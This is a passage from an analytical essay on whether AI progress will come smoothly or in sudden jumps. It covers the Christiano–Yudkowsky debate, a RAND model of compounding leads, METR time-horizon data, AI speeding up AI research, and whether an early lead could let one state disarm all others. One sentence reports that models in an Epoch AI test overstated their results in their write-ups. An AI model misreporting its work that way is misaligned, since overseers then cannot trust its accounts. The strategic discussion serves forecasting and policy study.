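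Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. A state has an army, and it can fund a secret project by taxing an economy that is growing through public technology, without having to sell anything.

Other states could still combine against the leader, as both Britain's opponents and its allies did at various times. Kokotajlo replied that sharing AI research is harder than joining an embargo, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also thought that a coalition would leak more secrets than a single project, since it has more members who might sell them. And he thought rivals were more likely to form two or three blocs of similar strength than to unite against the leader. His history gives this last point some support, since by his account several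 great powers of 1910 could each have conquered most of Africa and Asia if the others had not been in the way.

### When a lead feeds on itself

A lead might also give the leader the means to extend it, as when a richer country can afford more of the machines that made it rich. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to examine when this would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The report calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening and the follower has less and less chance of closing it.

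The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades, and after that everything depends on how the gaps affect one another. With plenty of hardware, and in slightly simplified notation, the equations are

dx/dt = −fx + bz

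dz/dt = cx − gz

Here x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use. On its own, the quality gap fades at rate f through imitation, and the use gap fades at rate g as the leader runs out of new uses. Wider use improves the AI by supplying data and experience, and b measures the strength of this effect. Better AI in turn encourages wider use, and c measures the strength of that effect. If f and g are both positive, the gaps close when fg > bc and grow when fg < bc.

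Say both gaps fade by 20 per cent a year, so that fg is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead doubles about every seven years. In the second case a bloc that starts 10 per cent richer is a little over twice as rich after 21 years, though its head start was no larger. (The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a doubling turns a 10 per cent lead into one of about 21 per cent.)

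If AI speeds up its own improvement, f is negative, so the quality gap grows by itself and the lead always compounds. Scarce hardware can also make a lead compound. It holds the leader back at first, but if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford, the shortage becomes a barrier for the follower. This happens when b is more than 0.2, given the same fading rates and the strongest reinvestment in the report's main simulations.

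### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about 21 per cent of runs. In another 28 per cent it was widening, but the leader was typically only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. In the remaining 51 per cent or so, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

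These shares depend heavily on the ranges. The report lets f range from −0.5 to 0.3, so in about 62 per cent of the runs AI progress feeds on itself by assumption, and the lead compounds automatically. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. In the rest, by the same arithmetic, the gap closed more often than not, and only about one run in eighteen reached a hundredfold. The thresholds are more useful than the shares, because they show what someone would have to measure to tell whether a real lead is growing or shrinking.

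The report also tests a policy called full-stack denial, which the follower starts once the leader is five times as rich. This restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that the policy prevented.

| Strength of the policy | AI speeds up its own progress | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
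| Strong | 12% | 93% |

A gentler policy, which only kept the leader's products out of other markets, never prevented more than a fifth.

Followers gained most by acting early, while the gap was small. Against self-improving AI, the strongest policy prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early, and about half as many if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength. That fits the self-improving cases better than the others, where the strong policy worked about equally well across a range of early starting points and a weak one did much worse. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 without it. A follower that waited for proof could therefore use up much of the time it had.

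The model has no third countries or alliances, so it omits one way past leads have ended. It also assumes that a follower tries no harder to catch up when it is far behind than when it is close. But in 1906 the arrival of *Dreadnought* pushed the German navy into work it had been avoiding. According to the report, if followers did try harder as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead settle at a large but finite size.

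## Whether the historical cases apply to AI

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued for days in an online chat about whether AI would improve smoothly or in a sudden leap. Both drew on the history of technology. Christiano thought it mostly showed that valuable inventions improve in small steps. Yudkowsky thought exceptions such as the atomic bomb were a better guide, because human intelligence looked to him like another exception.

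### The case for smooth progress

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful. When many well-funded teams are competing, one of them will build the worse version first and sell it. An AI powerful enough to take over the world should therefore come after weaker AIs have transformed the economy and made somebody very rich. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

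By the same argument, large gains remain to be found mainly where few people are looking. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years earlier than many experts had expected. Christiano attributed this to the field's move from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He did not expect anyone to repeat it in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars looking for such gains.

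Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on a version of this view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily over time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could increase sharply, and abilities could double within weeks while still rising smoothly relative to effort. Safety teams could still catch problems at a small scale, provided their own work sped up too.

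They argue that when thousands of researchers work on something, the work divides into many smaller problems. If each problem holds up the others, a breakthrough in one changes little until the rest catch up. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so it is steadier than progress on any one problem. For evidence, they cite AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, and they conclude that large jumps are rare in heavily optimised fields. The survey's support for this is mixed, because a third of its trends contained a large, robust jump but none of the six that measured a product's overall performance did.

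Past AI results fit the assumption better. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. But in another, predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power missed by up to 20 percentage points, which is a large error for anyone who needs to know whether a model can do a particular job.

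Progress on single tasks looks jumpier, partly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90 per cent a step it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. As in Yudkowsky's telephone number example, the underlying skill improves steadily. Shah and colleagues concede that the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters, since a user wants the whole answer. They found only a few cases in which a model went straight from guessing to more than 90 per cent, and two that they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

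Hanson reached a similar conclusion from a longer history. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He thought intelligence was mostly a collection of fairly specialised tools that people would have to build one by one. This view affected his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. If it were certain to come in a single lump, after an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half per cent chance of arriving each year, starting immediately. If it came in small steps, an early surprise would be very unlikely, and it would arrive close to the expected date, which Hanson put a century or more away.

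AI has improved much faster than he forecast, but mostly in ordinary steps, so someone can be right about how lumpy progress is and badly wrong about how fast it is. The milestones that AI Impacts measured are now old too. Neither the chess programs nor AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks in 2012, was ten years ahead of trend, but each did one narrow task.

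### The case for jumps

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano was generalising from the wrong kind of industry. Carmakers compete over many small improvements, so their products improve evenly. But some inventions do almost nothing until the last part is in place, and a historian can always find a precursor that contained nearly all the technology but had none of the effect. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. An hour before it worked, it was nearly ready but still useless.

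Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over ten thousand generations, a reaction shrinks to about a twenty-thousandth of its size if that number is 0.999, and grows about twenty-two-thousandfold if it is 1.001, a difference of 0.2 per cent. But the Chicago reactor's output doubled only about every two minutes once it passed the threshold, and its builders shut it down without difficulty. How abrupt a threshold feels depends on how long each round of growth takes, as well as on which side of the threshold one is.

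He also cited human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, and natural selection had time to change only a modest number of genes between them, yet only humans build reactors. This suggests that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so there was no pressure towards useful intermediate versions, whereas engineers have reason to build them. Hanson reads the research as showing that human culture and language came from several modest changes to the brain, and he said that evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind. The case is good evidence that such a leap is possible, but a single case is little evidence about whether engineers will find the leap before they have built many useful things that fall short of it.

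Even in a well-funded field, one group may find an idea before the others. Yudkowsky thought that a core research team often gains little from growing beyond about fifty people, so a small group could know something that larger and richer ones had missed.

The mechanism that most worries people today is AI that speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the change from having no very good machine to having many might be very short. Shah and colleagues set out a simple model of it. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A be the efficiency of the software. Then

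dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings come faster and faster.

If β is 1 and λ is 0.83, each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows. If λ is instead 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time, and an endless series that began with a doubling of six months would be over in less than four years, though real software would reach physical limits first. The ratio of λ to β was about 0.83 in computer chess, the best-measured field, with a standard error of 0.15. In other areas the typical estimate was above 1, but the data were too thin to be sure. The model leaves out the need to run experiments, which would slow progress, and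 the purchase of more computers, which would speed it up.

Christiano accepts that this feedback exists but thinks it will build up visibly, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is very good at it. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. Someone watching the doubling times shorten would have some warning, though perhaps less than a government would need.

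### What the Wright brothers showed

The two sides came closest to arguing over the same facts when they discussed the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky saw the first aeroplane as the work of a small group with an important insight. The brothers had concentrated on control and built a wind tunnel to test wings, and no earlier machine flew 80 per cent as well. The history supports him on this. The American scientist Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, many times what the brothers spent, but his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before theirs flew in December 1903.

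Christiano answered that the Wrights' aeroplane was almost worthless when it first flew. It took an industry to make aeroplanes good enough to matter, and their low initial value was also why so few people had been working on them. His two mutually supporting beliefs were that big results usually take a lot of work and that the more valuable a result would be, the more people are already trying for it. A secret like the Wrights' could survive because nobody expected to get rich from it.

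Later events favour Christiano on this point, because the first aeroplane was a jump in what people could do but gave its inventors neither a lasting lead nor much power. The Wright brothers stayed ahead for about five years. In 1908 Wilbur Wright amazed French crowds with flights no European could match, and the following July Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in an aircraft of his own.

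Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that no law of physics requires first versions to be weak. How much the first example of something can do depends on how it works, he argued, and a list of disappointing steam engines and telescopes would not have helped anyone predict the first atomic bomb. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that history provides a starting estimate, perhaps one chance in twenty, and that "entirely new physics" would be a good reason to abandon it. He saw nothing like that in AI, where the systems that might become generally intelligent looked to him like larger versions of existing ones.

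Bensinger thought Shah had started from the wrong estimate. He argued that the average technology was irrelevant because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in the form of human beings. He compared Shah's approach to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops sell no books. This is a fair reason to expect advanced AI to matter enormously, but a weaker reason to expect its effects to come suddenly. Our species existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a city, and the first AI of comparable ability will arrive among people who already have cities and science.

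Progress since 2021 has mostly gone as Shah expected. Companies have built AI systems with broader abilities by enlarging neural networks of a familiar type and training them in new ways. But the Wright brothers' case shows a weakness in Christiano's argument. Almost nobody was working on heavier-than-air flight, while flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly crowded field. After any surprise, a defender of smooth progress can say that few people were working on that particular method, so the argument rules out little unless someone defines the field beforehand.

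### Two forecasts from 2021

Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to bet, and they found one wide disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more. Christiano put it below 4 per cent and later raised his estimate to 8 per cent.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability, so it should move an undecided person modestly towards him. The result was not a complete surprise, though. A year earlier DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold, and in 2025 neither company's model solved the hardest problem.

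Christiano also guessed how income from a new kind of product, the AI coding assistant, would grow. He expected OpenAI's Codex to quickly reach some income below $10 million a year, which would then double annually, to at most about $160 million by 2025. By November of that year, six months after its general release, Anthropic's assistant alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so he gets little credit for the leap. The results of both of Christiano's forecasts suggest that he was too cautious about speed, but neither shows a jump that earlier systems had not led up to.

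### Steep trends and sudden results

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, which was seven months.

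Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 33 months. It took 20, so AI was about 13 months ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts would not count this as a substantial discontinuity, which requires a jump of ten years ahead of trend. But at the old pace, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold improvement. A threshold that high is of little use to people who have to prepare for sudden advances in AI.

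The trend itself has critics. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a poor guide to reliability and that the chart covers only software. The estimates for single models are also very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range spans almost four doublings, more than a year of progress at the current rate, so a single new point on the chart cannot establish or rule out a jump.

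OpenAI's mathematics results look more like a sudden break. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent.

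Steady improvement could produce this too. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve and a model's ability rises in equal steps. As its ability rises from three standard deviations below the average difficulty to two and then to one, the total number of problems it can solve goes from about 5 to 91 to 635. OpenAI also chose to publish everything on one day. Even if the underlying ability rose steadily, mathematicians still had hundreds of results to check at once.

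The best evidence on AI that speeds up its own development comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks with its internal data. As of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better successor), METR credited about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

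METR's measurements included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, with these included, the whole line has become steeper, so Anthropic's acceleration is lasting. This rules out the reading that public models alone allow, in which Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that several measures have risen faster since the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, but warns that the gain may be limited to tasks with easily checked answers.

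Inventing a new training method is a task of the other sort. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise one as good as a recent human method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. So AI can double the pace of research and still be poor at the kind of discovery that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

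### How far behind the rivals are

In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Soon afterwards it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If those lags still hold and time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can handle tasks 56 per cent as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks 26 per cent as long. Benchmarks probably make the trailing models look somewhat better than they are, because developers can train for the tests.

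The leading American companies are closer to each other than that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their Olympiad results within days of one another. Their unreleased models are harder to judge. Besides the three models that METR saw, OpenAI used an unreleased model for its mathematics, and Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap between the best private model and the best downloadable one must therefore be larger than it appears from the public figures. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI might still be small, since each has unreleased models, but no outsider has compared them.

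### Which conditions AI meets

The most important historical jumps happened under particular conditions, and AI meets some of those conditions much more fully inside the companies that build it than elsewhere.

| Condition | Past case | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress nears a threshold | Atlantic flight, 1919 | Met for many tasks |
| One step removes the largest cost | Aluminium | Partly met, in coding |
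| Opponents have no warning | Peru, 1532 | Mostly unmet among rivals |
| Copying is slow | Stealth aircraft | Unmet for models, partly met for hardware |
| Few other changes are needed | Atlantic cable, 1866 | Met in AI research, unmet in most industries |

The largest threshold still ahead is probably AI research that needs no people. Until then, human researchers limit how fast AI can speed up its own progress. People could forecast this threshold from trends, much as they could have forecast the speed of the R-7 missile, but different trends point to different dates. METR's time horizons suggest that it is near, while the tests of invention suggest that automating part of the work is still some way off.

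The arithmetic of aluminium's cost also applies to AI. If AI removes a fraction *s* of the time that research takes, research becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. By METR's figures, AI has sped up research by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, so it has removed a little over 40 per cent of the time. Removing another 40 percentage points would make research roughly five or six times as fast as it was without AI. But the remaining time may be the part that AI can reduce least, such as waiting for experiments and deciding which ones to run, as with alumina after sodium was eliminated from aluminium production. METR examined these bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

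The Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs, whereas rival AI companies hire from one another, read the same papers and can use each other's products. The public and most governments know less than these companies do. Even specialists underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

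Rivals can copy or reinvent AI models within months. Large stocks of advanced chips are much harder to reproduce, and a leader could keep an advantage in them for years, which is why hardware matters so much in RAND's model of compounding leads. The closest historical case is stealth aircraft, where the difficulty also lies in manufacturing rather than in knowing what to make.

An AI company can use a better model in its own research without changing much else. It already has the data, computers and engineers, and one management controls them, as one government controlled the Manhattan Project. Mathematics needs even fewer changes, because a computer can check many proofs. A hospital or factory has to change much more, so Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will be absorbed slowly is strongest there. AI could therefore advance suddenly in the laboratory while most of the economy changed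 gradually. Yudkowsky expected something like this, because he thought regulation would hold back nearly everything else.

### Whether a small lead would be decisive

Some people think only progress in the laboratory matters, a view Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does nearly all AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so whoever gets there first, even by a few months, will eventually be able to disarm everyone else. A strategy paper that Amadori and colleagues quote compares a country that alone had superintelligent AI to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

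The Spanish conquests offer limited encouragement to the leader in an AI race. Cortés needed a very large army of local allies even against enemies without horses or steel, whereas a state that lost the race by a few months would have nearly the same AI as the winner. Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa is a better precedent for the leader, but Atahualpa did not know what he was facing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it did not, other countries could at least resist together and might catch up, so losing the race would be far less terrible than advocates of racing claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the advantage is too doubtful to justify the extra risk of racing. The American atomic monopoly supports their doubts, since it lasted four years without bringing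 the Soviet Union under control. It is weaker evidence if a country's AI can itself widen that country's lead, which a stock of bombs could not do.

*Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) gives a reason why a very capable new weapon may be worth less than it seems. It adds a fourth move to the game, Dynamite, which only one player can use. Dynamite beats Rock and Paper and loses to Scissors. The other player responds by throwing Scissors more often, four times in nine, and the player with Dynamite exploits this by throwing Rock four times in nine and Dynamite only a third of the time. If both play optimally, Dynamite raises its holder's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 55.6 per cent.

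The advantage shrinks when there are more moves. In Lohn's larger version of the game, if Dynamite fails to beat nine of the opponent's moves, the holder wins only about 50.5 per cent of the time. Much of the value comes from forcing the opponent into worse choices, so how often someone uses a new technology may be a poor guide to its value.

The loser of such a game can play again, but a conquered state cannot. The result also requires at least one move that beats Dynamite, because otherwise its holder wins every time. For a state with nuclear weapons, the obvious counter to an opponent with better AI is the threat of retaliation. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to remove that threat, through much better missile defences or cyberattacks that disable the weapons before launch. No country has publicly shown that it can do either.
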